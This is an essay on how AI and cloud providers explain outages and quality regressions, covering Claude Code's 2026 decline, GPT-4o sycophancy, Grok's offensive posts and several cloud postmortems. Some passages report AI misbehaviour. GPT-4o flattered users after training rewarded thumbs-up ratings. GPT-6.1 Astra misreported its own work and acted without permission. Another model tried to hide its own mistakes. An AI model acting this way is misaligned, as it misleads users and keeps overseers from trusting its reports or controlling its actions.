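The second change had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. If a developer returned to a session after 70 minutes away, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see its edits but had less and less record of why it had made them. Users found it forgetful and repetitive.

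This also broke Anthropic's caching, which avoids reprocessing the same conversation at each step. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran out of their allowance sooner than they expected.

In the third change, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction in the 20 April release.

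### Why staff could not reproduce the fault

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but neither its employees' use of Claude Code nor its evaluations showed the problem at first. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and evaluations normally run from start to finish without a pause. Two unrelated experiments also hindered the investigation. One ran only inside the company and changed how messages queued. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

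The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic later ran its own AI reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. These promises are better than September's because each specifies a practice that was missing. Outsiders still can't check these three unless Anthropic publishes the results, but they can check a fourth, which is to explain product decisions through a new account on X and in threads on GitHub.

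Anthropic may have improved its evaluations after the first decline, even though a second followed. The 2025 faults were in the servers, and Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and servers were working properly. The newer evaluations may have helped with that, but they apparently covered the harness less well.

### The argument over delay and motives

Fortune reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) that some users felt "gaslit" after Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong, and later that it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Fortune that "a month to get this out is crummy." The rentierdigital.xyz blog post *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* points out that an AI director at the chip company AMD had filed an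 analysis of 6,852 sessions on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem.

Anthropic replied to Fortune that the problems had specific technical causes and had been documented in full. It had also listed the earlier changes in its public changelog. But a changelog describes what a company thinks it is releasing, so readers couldn't have learned about a bug from it.

The repairs were quicker than the explanation. Within eight days of the AMD analysis, Anthropic had restored the higher effort setting and fixed the deletion bug. It then waited another 13 days to describe the bug publicly. There may have been a reason to hold the full postmortem until engineers had found the third problem, but a short notice on 10 April would have told people that they hadn't imagined the first two:

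> **Degraded quality in Claude Code, 26 March to 10 April (fixed)**
>
> If you returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude may have kept forgetting why it had made earlier edits. This affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but not the API. We suggest updating to version 2.1.101, starting a new session, and reviewing any important code that Claude wrote in long sessions during this period. The fault may also have used up your allowance too quickly. We will announce by 17 April what we are doing about that.

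Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude because it was short of computing power. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but has said that it never degrades its models on purpose. The deletion bug is poor evidence for the theory, because it made Anthropic reprocess more text. The effort setting is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic chose it knowing that it would make answers slightly worse. The setting also saved computing power, even if the aim was to shorten waits.

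The statement "we never intentionally degrade our models" can be true of the models and still leave out what users care about. In a clearer report, the company would state for each change whether it made the change on purpose, whether it expected worse answers, and whether the change saved it money or capacity. The company changed the effort setting on purpose, expected slightly worse answers, and almost certainly saved money or capacity.

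The postmortem also says little about scale. In 2025, Anthropic gave the share of requests affected by the routing fault and the share of Claude Code users who encountered it. In 2026, it gave neither the share of sessions that hit the deletion bug nor the size of the drop caused by medium effort. Others published their own figures. Kennedy's team measured a 47% fall in code quality, which cannot be compared directly with the 3% drop because the two figures measure different things and the 3% covers only the length limit. Fortune also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. The much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so those tests are not evidence of a recent decline.

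None of the three changes was live between 10 and 16 April. The deletion bug could still have affected people who hadn't updated Claude Code, but the postmortem doesn't otherwise explain complaints from those days. InfoQ (2026) reports another possible cause that users raised and Anthropic didn't address. Claude Code sometimes passes work to Haiku, a cheaper model, and shows this only in its detailed logs. One commenter worried most about automated jobs, where nobody would notice a poor answer and correct it.

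### Compensation for worse answers

On 23 April, Anthropic reset the usage allowances of all its subscribers. OpenAI did the same after its July 2026 outages. A reset is quick, and it suits the deletion bug fairly well because that bug had been using up people's allowances.

The reset compensated people unevenly for poor answers. For a subscriber paying $20 a month with a weekly allowance, it was worth at most the price of a week, about $4.60. Someone who had used 90% of the allowance would gain nearly all of that, while someone whose new week had just begun would gain almost nothing. At least one of the three changes was live on about 41 days, for which the subscriber had paid roughly $27. A full refund would have been too much, because Claude Code was still useful on those days, but the value of the reset had little to do with how badly each person was affected. People who had already cancelled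 and developers who pay per token got nothing.

The AWS and Google contracts don't cover worse answers. They count only server errors against uptime, so a model could answer every question wrongly for a month and still have 100% uptime.

A contract that promised good answers would be hard to write because the two sides would argue about what counts as good. A more practical promise would be to credit the cost of affected requests automatically when the provider confirms a fault and can identify them. Anthropic evidently had most of the data for this in 2025, since it worked out what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers. For changes that affect everyone, such as a lower default, a provider could offer subscribers a fixed credit for each affected week. The postmortem should explain who qualifies for credit and how the company chose the amount.

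### When the investigation finds no single cause

Providers that investigate complaints sometimes find only small problems, as OpenAI did with Codex in October 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported on behalf of the Codex team that it had found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

OpenAI announced the investigation before it had any results. It improved its feedback tool so engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved its own employees to the same setup as customers, six months before Anthropic promised something similar.

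The team found several real but limited problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it.
- Codex summarises a long conversation when it runs out of room, and answers got worse each time it did so. More sessions were reaching that point than before.
- A bug in how Codex chose tokens made it switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions.
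- When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote a new one, which was risky if something interrupted it.

The report also lists possible causes the team ruled out. Evaluations showed no harm from two months of prompt changes or from web search. Engineers found two extra blank lines in the instructions sent to the model and concluded that they made no difference. Lists like this keep people from investigating the same causes again and let outsiders look for what the team didn't test.

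An outside developer, johnzfitch, apparently found a regression that OpenAI's investigation had missed. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, he writes that a security change to the Codex program, released on 1 October 2025, caused it. He reported it on 8 January 2026 with a cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements, and he dates the fix to the following day. This is his own account, and the regression wouldn't explain complaints from September. Still, OpenAI was wise to write that it had "not found" a large problem rather than that there wasn't one.

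### When a model's behaviour changes

Some updates leave a model as capable as before but change how it responds to users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

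OpenAI then published two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* at the end of April 2025 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | "Last week" | A timeline by day |
| Cause | Too much attention to short-term feedback | Several changes that may have combined, including a new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| Why tests missed it | Not explained | No test for sycophancy before release, and good results in trials with users |
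| Warnings | Not mentioned | Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off" |
| Announcement of the update | Not mentioned | OpenAI admits that it should have announced it |

The second report explains the likely cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added users' ratings to the scores. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably rewarded flattery and reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part".

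The most valuable admission is that OpenAI chose to trust good test results over a few testers' sense that something was wrong. Other companies face the same choice before every release. Willison had called the first report "relatively thin", and he compared the second to a good outage postmortem. The first was still worth publishing because it told users that OpenAI had withdrawn the update, and its brief explanation of the cause was incomplete but roughly right.

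Neither report measures how much more sycophantic the model became. A year later, OpenAI published a better report on a less serious problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins so often, and gives figures for the change. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that its training had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures when the model was playing the Nerdy character, and that the habit had spread to its other answers.

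OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so it added an instruction to Codex's system prompt as a stopgap. It also published a command for users who wanted to restore the mentions of goblins. But Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that OpenAI published the explanation only after outsiders had spotted the instruction in a public copy of the prompt.

### Grok's offensive posts

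In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and invoked Hitler. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which made the users sound largely responsible. xAI later blamed its own software. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company wrote that an update at about 06:00 UTC on 8 July had brought retired instructions back into use for 16 hours.

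xAI's later explanation is much better. It gives a start time and a duration, and it traces the problem to the instructions around the model, so readers know that the company could remove the immediate cause without retraining Grok. xAI also identified some of the instruction lines responsible. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the update made Grok draw on X users' posts, including extremist ones.

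However, the retired instructions may not have been the only cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. A full report would explain whether that line contributed, which xAI could perhaps test by running Grok with and without it, as Anthropic did with its length limit. It would also explain why the retired instructions were still in the code and what tests the update had passed.

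Journalists could raise the question because xAI's instructions were public. After the incident, xAI published the new system prompt on GitHub, so outsiders can check that the lines xAI blamed are gone, though the prompt alone doesn't show whether the rest of the system will use it.

### Keeping promises about behaviour

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when a model's metrics looked good. In September 2026, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The model was better than its predecessor in other ways.

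This is good evidence that OpenAI kept the promise at least once. Customers can't see how often it released a model despite similar warnings. OpenAI could tell them by listing, with each new model, the behaviour problems it knew about and accepted.

OpenAI also disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that month, CBS News reports in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The company promised to report such incidents more systematically, according to *AI se snažila skrývat vlastní chyby* ("AI tried to hide its own mistakes") on the Czech news site Novinky.cz.

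### Does a quality fault belong on the status page?

A status page should report a confirmed quality fault even after the fault has ended. Anthropic's notice of 29 August 2025 came more than a day after Opus 4.1 had recovered, but it still let people identify work that might need checking.

The usual labels don't fit these faults, though. IsDown lists Anthropic's August notice as "minor" and, in another *Outage in Anthropic* entry (2025), the September one as "major", but readers can't tell from either word that the problem was bad answers. Providers should add a separate "degraded quality" label and leave these faults out of the uptime figure, since nobody can convert a slightly worse answer into minutes of downtime.

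Deciding what to do is harder before anyone has confirmed a fault. If a provider posted a notice whenever complaints rose, the page would nearly always have one, and users would blame the reported problem for every mistake the model made. But waiting for proof may take weeks, as it did for Anthropic. OpenAI's Codex investigation suggests a reasonable middle course. Once a company has assigned engineers to a set of complaints, it can announce that it is investigating, say that it hasn't confirmed a fault, and ask for examples. The examples often lead to the solution. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible cases helped it find the 2026 faults.

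How urgently a provider reports a change in a model's behaviour should depend more on the potential harm than on how many people notice. The provider can explain a harmless quirk, such as frequent mentions of goblins, in a later blog post. If the model encourages impulsive decisions or posts hate speech, the provider needs to post a notice immediately, both on the status page and inside the product, because most of the people the model could hurt will never visit a status page.

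### Announcing changes to defaults and prompts

One user quoted by InfoQ thought publishing test results for a product and then changing its system prompt was deceptive, and asked Anthropic to "at least tell users". After the first GPT-4o report, a ChatGPT user on OpenAI's forum similarly asked, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, for a way to follow the model's changes from day to day. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, along with their known limitations. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI told subscribers in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that the new version would be more reliable with facts and give more focused answers.

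Companies have reasons not to announce every change. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on or off, and was working on 80 more. Few customers would read a notice about each one. Some changes are also experiments, and people who know they have the new version may judge it differently. For example, if a company announces that it has made a model faster, some users will believe it has become less intelligent.

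An announcement doesn't prevent harm by itself. Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a message inside Claude Code, then added start-up notices and an easier way to change the setting, but most people kept the default. Many probably never connected the worse answers with a message they had dismissed weeks earlier.

Providers should give advance notice when they expect a change to make some answers worse in return for speed or lower cost. A week would let a business test its automated jobs and choose the old setting. OpenAI's August notice appeared on the day of the change, which is fine for someone chatting but too late for a company that has to check its product first. For other changes to prompts and defaults, a dated public log is enough if it gives the version number and the exact wording of any new instruction. With such a log, a Claude Code user whose results got worse on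 16 April 2026 could have found the 25-word limit the same day, removed it in a test and told Anthropic what happened.

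## What a provider may leave out

Providers have good reasons to keep some things out of a public report. Most of these reasons apply to a single detail, such as a name or a number, which the provider can omit while still explaining the failure.

### Security flaws that are still open

A report that describes a security hole before it is fixed can show attackers how to exploit it. If other companies run the same software, the danger lasts until they have installed the fix too. This is the best reason to withhold details, and regulators accept it. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents, but let them omit technical details that would impede the response or repair.

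A provider's reason for not disclosing a security hole ends once the hole is closed. During an outage on 12 June 2025, Cloudflare switched off part of Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, so that the test wouldn't lock visitors out of websites. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) disclosed that while that part was off, someone could have used the same proof of passing the test more than once. Announcing this during the outage would have invited abuse. Cloudflare published it afterwards, which gave website owners a period to check in their logs.

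When a repair takes weeks, the provider can still publish the type of flaw and a date for the rest. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, does something similar with flaws it finds in other companies' products. It normally gives the company 90 days to fix a flaw, and since 2025 it has announced within about a week which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without technical details. An AI provider could write:

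> A flaw in how we check access keys made this outage worse. We have found no sign that anyone has exploited it. We will publish the details by 30 September, after customers have had time to update.

### Customers' names and private reports

A provider may leave out the names of affected customers. A customer may not want competitors to know which provider it uses or that its product was down, and its contract may forbid the provider from disclosing either. Other readers lose very little without the names, because they mainly need to know how many customers had trouble and what those customers had in common.

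Affected customers need details beyond those in the public report, such as a list of their own failed requests or missing records. The provider can give them these in a private report. Google Cloud's personalised *Service Health* page, for example, includes alerts and logs for incidents that affect a customer's own projects.

Private notices can also be faster. On 24 April 2026, customers in one of Microsoft's US regions began having trouble creating and updating resources at 11:30 UTC. Microsoft sent automatic notices to some of them at 11:59 but didn't post on its public page until 15:36. After a power failure in December 2024, affected customers started getting messages within six minutes, according to a copy of Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and Microsoft posted on its public page more than two hours later.

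But a private notice works only if the provider knows whom to tell. In the April incident, Microsoft twice had to add customers to its notification list, and it didn't notify everyone with resources in the region until 17:19. Customers missing from the earlier lists would have found nothing on the public page for the first four hours. In January 2026, Microsoft posted an Azure OpenAI fault on its public page because it was taking too long to work out which customers were affected.

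Private reports also don't reach people who depend on the provider indirectly, or companies that are still choosing one. When the Azure OpenAI Service failed in several regions on 29 May 2026, Microsoft published a short account and promised the final review to "all impacted customers". A company comparing AI providers that summer might never have seen the final review. Providers should publish the explanation and use private reports to add each customer's own data.

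### Suppliers' names

A provider may have promised its supplier confidentiality. Early in an incident, it may also blame the wrong company, and even blaming the right one can look like an attempt to avoid responsibility. The outage of 12 June 2025 is a good test of these arguments against naming a supplier, because Cloudflare and its supplier, Google Cloud, both published detailed accounts.

Google's failure began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each API request is authorised and within the customer's limits. On 29 May, Google had added a feature to it that couldn't handle blank fields. Nothing used the new code until 12 June, when someone inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Ventrata, a Google customer, reposted Google's full report in its status entry *Google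 Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The start and end times for Google below come from CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*.

| | Google's account | Cloudflare's account |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Service Control | Workers KV, a storage service that many Cloudflare products need |
| Cause | New code without error handling, and a policy with blank fields | An outage at "a third-party cloud provider", and dependence on one central data store |
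| Impact | "Increased 503 errors", with no percentage | 90.22% of Workers KV requests failed, with details for each product |
| Time (UTC) | 17:51 to 01:18 the next day | 17:52 to 20:28 |
| Responsibility | Apologises to customers and their users | "This was a failure on our part" |
| Main promises | Spread policy data gradually, and let requests through if a check fails | Stop depending on any single storage provider |
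| Names the other company | No | No |

Cloudflare accepted responsibility without hiding the supplier's part. Hartman and Desai called the supplier's failure the trigger but wrote that Cloudflare was "ultimately responsible for our chosen dependencies". They could have named the supplier, Google, in that sentence without making it an excuse.

Cloudflare had already named Google elsewhere, with a spokesperson quoted in CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* (2025) as saying, "This is a Google Cloud outage." On its status page, Cloudflare blamed only "a 3rd party service" at 19:57 UTC. Google had publicly acknowledged its own outage more than an hour earlier, so there was little risk of accusing the wrong company. Craft CMS's *Craft Cloud is experiencing issues* (2025) passed the vague wording on to Craft's customers. Even after both reports were out, Hicks could write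 only that "it seems" some of Cloudflare's storage relied on Google. GitLab, another Google customer, was more direct and named the Google Cloud outage in the title of its *Incident Review*.

A Cloudflare customer who read both accounts could learn several things that neither company explained alone, starting with why the outage may have lasted so long. Google finished switching off the faulty code within about 40 minutes. But in its large central US region, the restarted copies of Service Control all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it, because Google hadn't programmed them to wait random intervals between attempts. That region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, which would be around 20:30 UTC. Cloudflare's services began to recover at 20:23, so its storage may well have depended on that region, and the overload may have caused most of Cloudflare's outage. This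 is an inference, but Google's status page was still reporting only signs of recovery there at 21:00.

The customer could also see that the two lists of promises deal with different risks. If Google spreads policy data gradually, this failure is less likely to happen again, but Cloudflare would still be exposed to any other failure at its only storage supplier. A business that kept a backup on Google Cloud in case Cloudflare failed would need the supplier's name to discover that both could fail together.

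In June, Cloudflare wrote that it "had a gap in coverage" after removing a storage provider. Robinson and Trautmann later explained in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Cloudflare had chosen to rely on one provider earlier that year, knowing that this increased the risk, because keeping two sets of data consistent had become too troublesome. It couldn't quickly switch back during the outage because it had dismantled the old arrangement. The company now also stores all the data on its own systems.

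That article gives one good argument for anonymity. Robinson and Trautmann write that the provider Cloudflare dropped had relatively high error rates and worryingly low request limits. They might have been less frank if they had named it. But that provider played no part in the outage, so customers didn't need its name.

OpenAI didn't name the infrastructure provider in its report of 23 July 2026, but the details closely match a Microsoft outage. Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (2026) puts the start of Microsoft's outage at 14:44 UTC and the end of its rollback at 18:26, the same times OpenAI gave. MongoDB's *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026) named Azure during the outage. If Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier, OpenAI's customers could have learned much more from Microsoft's later review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage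 from July 23, ’26* (2026). Microsoft's safety check had tested each network device separately, so it approved a change that disconnected all of them at once. The automatic rollback then failed because it needed the connection that the change had cut.

If a contract forbids naming the supplier, the provider can still publish the type of supplier, the region, and the reason its own service had no working alternative. If the contract allows it, the provider can also give the name privately to business customers who need to check their backups. It can ask for permission to publish the name when the contract comes up for renewal.

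### Capacity and hardware

A provider may leave out the size of its chip supply, which competitors could use to estimate its costs and plans, and chip sellers could use in negotiations. It may also leave out exact limits, such as how many requests a login service can handle before it fails, because they are useful to attackers.

Readers can usually manage with ratios. OpenAI wrote that its routing change of 14 July 2026 had concentrated traffic on "a smaller subset of available capacity". That could mean servers with twice their normal load or 20 times. Suppose the change sent 80% of the traffic to 20% of the capacity, and that traffic is normally spread evenly. Then

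load compared with normal = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4

Engineers at other companies could use that ratio to judge whether their own spare capacity would survive a similar mistake, but nobody could work out how many servers OpenAI has from it. Microsoft published this kind of ratio for its Swedish outage.

Companies also reveal absolute figures when they have good news. In an article about a successful redesign, Robinson and Trautmann write that Cloudflare's Workers KV holds hundreds of billions of entries and handles millions of reads per second, so Cloudflare evidently didn't consider those numbers too sensitive to publish.

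A provider can leave out how many chips it has and where they are. It should name the type of hardware if the fault depended on it, as Anthropic did with Google's TPUs in 2025.

### Lawsuits and legal review

Customers who sue a provider can quote its incident report against it, so a cautious lawyer may replace "This was a failure on our part" with "some users experienced issues". This caution is usually excessive for an ordinary outage, since cloud contracts often make service credits the only remedy for downtime. Lawyers have more reason to worry when a failure has exposed personal data or injured someone.

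American law partly protects a postmortem's list of corrective actions. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can't use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, though courts may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible. Many courts apply the rule to the repair but not to the investigation behind it, so the explanation of the cause has less protection. Courts also disagree about whether the rule covers contract disputes.

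Some companies try to protect the whole investigation by having lawyers run it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held for attorney-client privilege in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981).

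A company may have to disclose an incident report in a lawsuit even if its lawyers commissioned the report. After Capital One's data breach in 2019, the bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate and write a report, which the bank shared with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a very similar one even without a lawsuit. By that reasoning, a postmortem that engineers write after every major incident is unlikely to be protected, even if someone marks it "privileged".

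Legal caution can also stop a company from learning about its own failures. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with cyberattacks. It found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or not to write a report at all. The study covers security breaches, which lead to lawsuits more often than outages do, but an AI provider that adopted the same practices could lack written findings on which to base a postmortem.

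It is better for engineers to describe the timeline, causes and repairs in a public report and for lawyers to assess the company's liability in a separate confidential memo. Lawyers should still review the public report, and they can remove speculation, personal data and words with a legal meaning, such as "negligent". If they want to remove any other fact, they should have to say what harm publishing it would do.

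### Whether disclosure costs trust

Experiments on crisis communication mostly suggest that customers trust a company more when it reveals bad news before someone else does, though managers may also fear that a frank report will reduce trust. Researchers call this early disclosure "stealing thunder". In an experiment reported in *Stealing thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005), people rated a company as more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when they first heard about it from another party.

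In *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, Claeys and Cauberghe (2012) varied who disclosed a crisis first and how the company responded. A company that disclosed the crisis first could protect its reputation with plain information. If others disclosed it first, the company needed a response meant to repair its reputation, such as an apology.

The best response to an accusation also depends on the kind of failure. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed people a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. When the accusation was incompetence, an apology restored more trust than a denial. When it was dishonesty, a denial worked better, but it did worse than an apology if evidence of guilt came out later. An outage is usually a failure of competence, so admitting it should be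 fairly safe. The suspicion that an AI company secretly weakened its model is about honesty, and the company should deny it only if it is sure that later evidence won't contradict the denial.

These experiments are a rough guide at best, because they measured people's first impressions of invented cases, not whether paying customers stayed for another year. They also didn't compare detailed technical explanations with short ones. And users usually notice an outage before the provider announces it, so the provider can be the first to disclose only what they haven't discovered, such as the cause or a loss of data.

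No published experiment seems to have tested how the detail in a technical postmortem affects trust. A provider could test this after an incident by sending half its customers a two-sentence email and the other half a full explanation, with a link to the same public report in both. It could then compare the two groups' contract renewal rates.

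## What published reports contain in practice

Most of the reports described so far are long accounts of serious failures, and they are not typical. Several research groups have collected large numbers of public incident reports. Many of these reports are short, and readers can seldom learn the cause of the incident.

### Reports from the big cloud providers

For *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026), Chu, Ilager and colleagues collected 3,087 reports that AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had posted online. To test how well language models could extract facts such as an incident's start time, they listed the facts they could look for in each provider's reports.

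| Provider | Period | Reports | Average length | Root cause on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 2016–2022 | 774 | 151 words | No |
| Azure | 2019–2024 | 127 | 575 words | Yes |
| Google Cloud | 2016–2021 | 2,186 | 533 words | No |

The researchers looked for root causes only in Azure's reports because AWS and Google Cloud "do not disclose detailed root cause information". That isn't always true, since AWS explained its 2017 storage outage in detail and Google did the same for its London outage. The researchers seem to have collected different kinds of document. Their example of an AWS report is a dashboard notice about delayed monitoring data in Ireland, and most of the 774 were probably like it, since the average length was 151 words. Azure's 127 reports come from its public history page, which mainly covers broad incidents and includes full reviews.

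Google's reports are almost as long as Azure's, but length is a poor guide to content because a Google entry keeps all its live updates, which add words without necessarily explaining anything.

The models also had trouble identifying when Google's incidents began. The best result for start times matched the human labels in all of Azure's labelled reports and 96% of AWS's, but only 65% of Google's. One likely reason is that a Google entry contains many times, including one for each update. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, but a customer in a hurry could make the same mistake.

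Classifying causes was harder still, and no model matched the human labels on more than 74% of Azure's reports. Chu and colleagues allowed several symptoms per incident but only one category of cause, so some of the mismatches may involve incidents with causes in more than one category.

### Status entries about AI services

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025), covers AI companies. They collected every incident report up to the end of August 2024 from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. They excluded five reports with labels in an unusual order, which left 537.

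| Labels in the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Investigating, monitoring, resolved | 24.4% |
| Investigating, resolved | 20.5% |
| All four states, no postmortem | 14.3% |
| Resolved only | 11.6% |
| Any combination with a postmortem | 6.1% |
| Other combinations | 23.1% |

Only 33 reports included a postmortem. OpenAI wrote 29 of them, covering 8% of its incidents, and Anthropic and Character.AI wrote two each. Chu and colleagues conclude that operators do not tell users what state a failure is in. The missing "identified" labels are weak evidence for that, since companies use the label loosely. The "resolved only" reports are better evidence, because the status page was no help to users during those incidents.

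When companies published a postmortem, they did so about four days after closing the incident, on average. The paper's text gives 2.94 days, but that is probably a mistake, because 2.94 is the average repair time in hours from another column of the same table.

The study also reports that 71.79% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services (the API, the Claude app and the developer console), while 8.20% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services. But these percentages count an incident once for every service it affected, so the paper's chart shows 168 Anthropic incidents affecting all three services, although Anthropic had posted only 141 reports. Counting each incident once gives about 54% for Anthropic and 3% for OpenAI. Anthropic's incidents still spread much more widely, at least according to the components its staff attached to them.

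Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies, and suggest using one provider as a backup for another. However, in their data, ChatGPT had an outage on 24% of the days when Claude did (7 of 29), compared with 11% of all days. With so few days, this difference could be chance. Both companies also post more incidents on weekdays, which would make some overlap likely even if their systems had nothing in common.

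These findings depend on what the companies chose to post, because the study's dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), comes entirely from the providers' uptime and history pages. The weekday pattern could partly reflect when staff are at work to write notices, though heavier use is an obvious explanation too. The researchers acknowledge the self-reporting bias, but cite earlier work suggesting that companies find it difficult to hide failures that many users notice. That argument is reasonable for a day-long ChatGPT outage, but less convincing for a ten-minute fault in one model or for worse answers, which users may not recognise as a fault at all.

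The data also contain little information about causes. Ranganathan and colleagues could classify causes because they had Microsoft's internal records, but outsiders can seldom do that from a status page.

### Why incident counts mislead

In February 2026, Anthropic posted 55 incidents, OpenAI posted 23, Google posted one for Gemini, and xAI posted none, according to IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026). IsDown warns against ranking the providers' reliability by these counts, because a provider that posts more incidents may simply disclose more of them.

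Companies also have different thresholds for opening an entry. Anthropic's 55 entries include problems with buying credits and with skills that users had created, which another company might not have posted. These differences can have a large effect on the counts. Over six years, Google Cloud published 2,186 reports (about 364 a year) and Azure published 127 (about 21 a year), but this doesn't mean that Google Cloud fails 17 times as often.

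A company can also split one problem into several entries. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic often limits an incident to specific models. On 25 February, Anthropic closed *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) at 16:22 UTC and opened *Elevated error rates across multiple models* (2026) 53 minutes later. Neither entry gives a cause, so readers can't tell whether the first fault had returned. If it had, and Anthropic had reopened the first entry, its incident total for February would have been 54 instead of 55.

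Researchers' collections of incident reports grow for reasons unrelated to reliability. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) gathers public incident reports from many companies. Its 2021 edition covered 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. For the 2022 edition, Verica examined nearly 10,000 incidents, a roughly fivefold increase that does not reflect a matching fall in software reliability.

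User complaints provide a partial check on published reports, because providers don't control them. Ookla, which runs the complaint site Downdetector, counted the days on which US complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that four major AI apps had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Anthropic's long list of incidents in February therefore reflects at least some real service problems, as well as any greater openness.

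If Ookla took each median over the whole period of about 15 months, a fast-growing service would pass the threshold more easily at the end than at the beginning, even if its reliability did not change.

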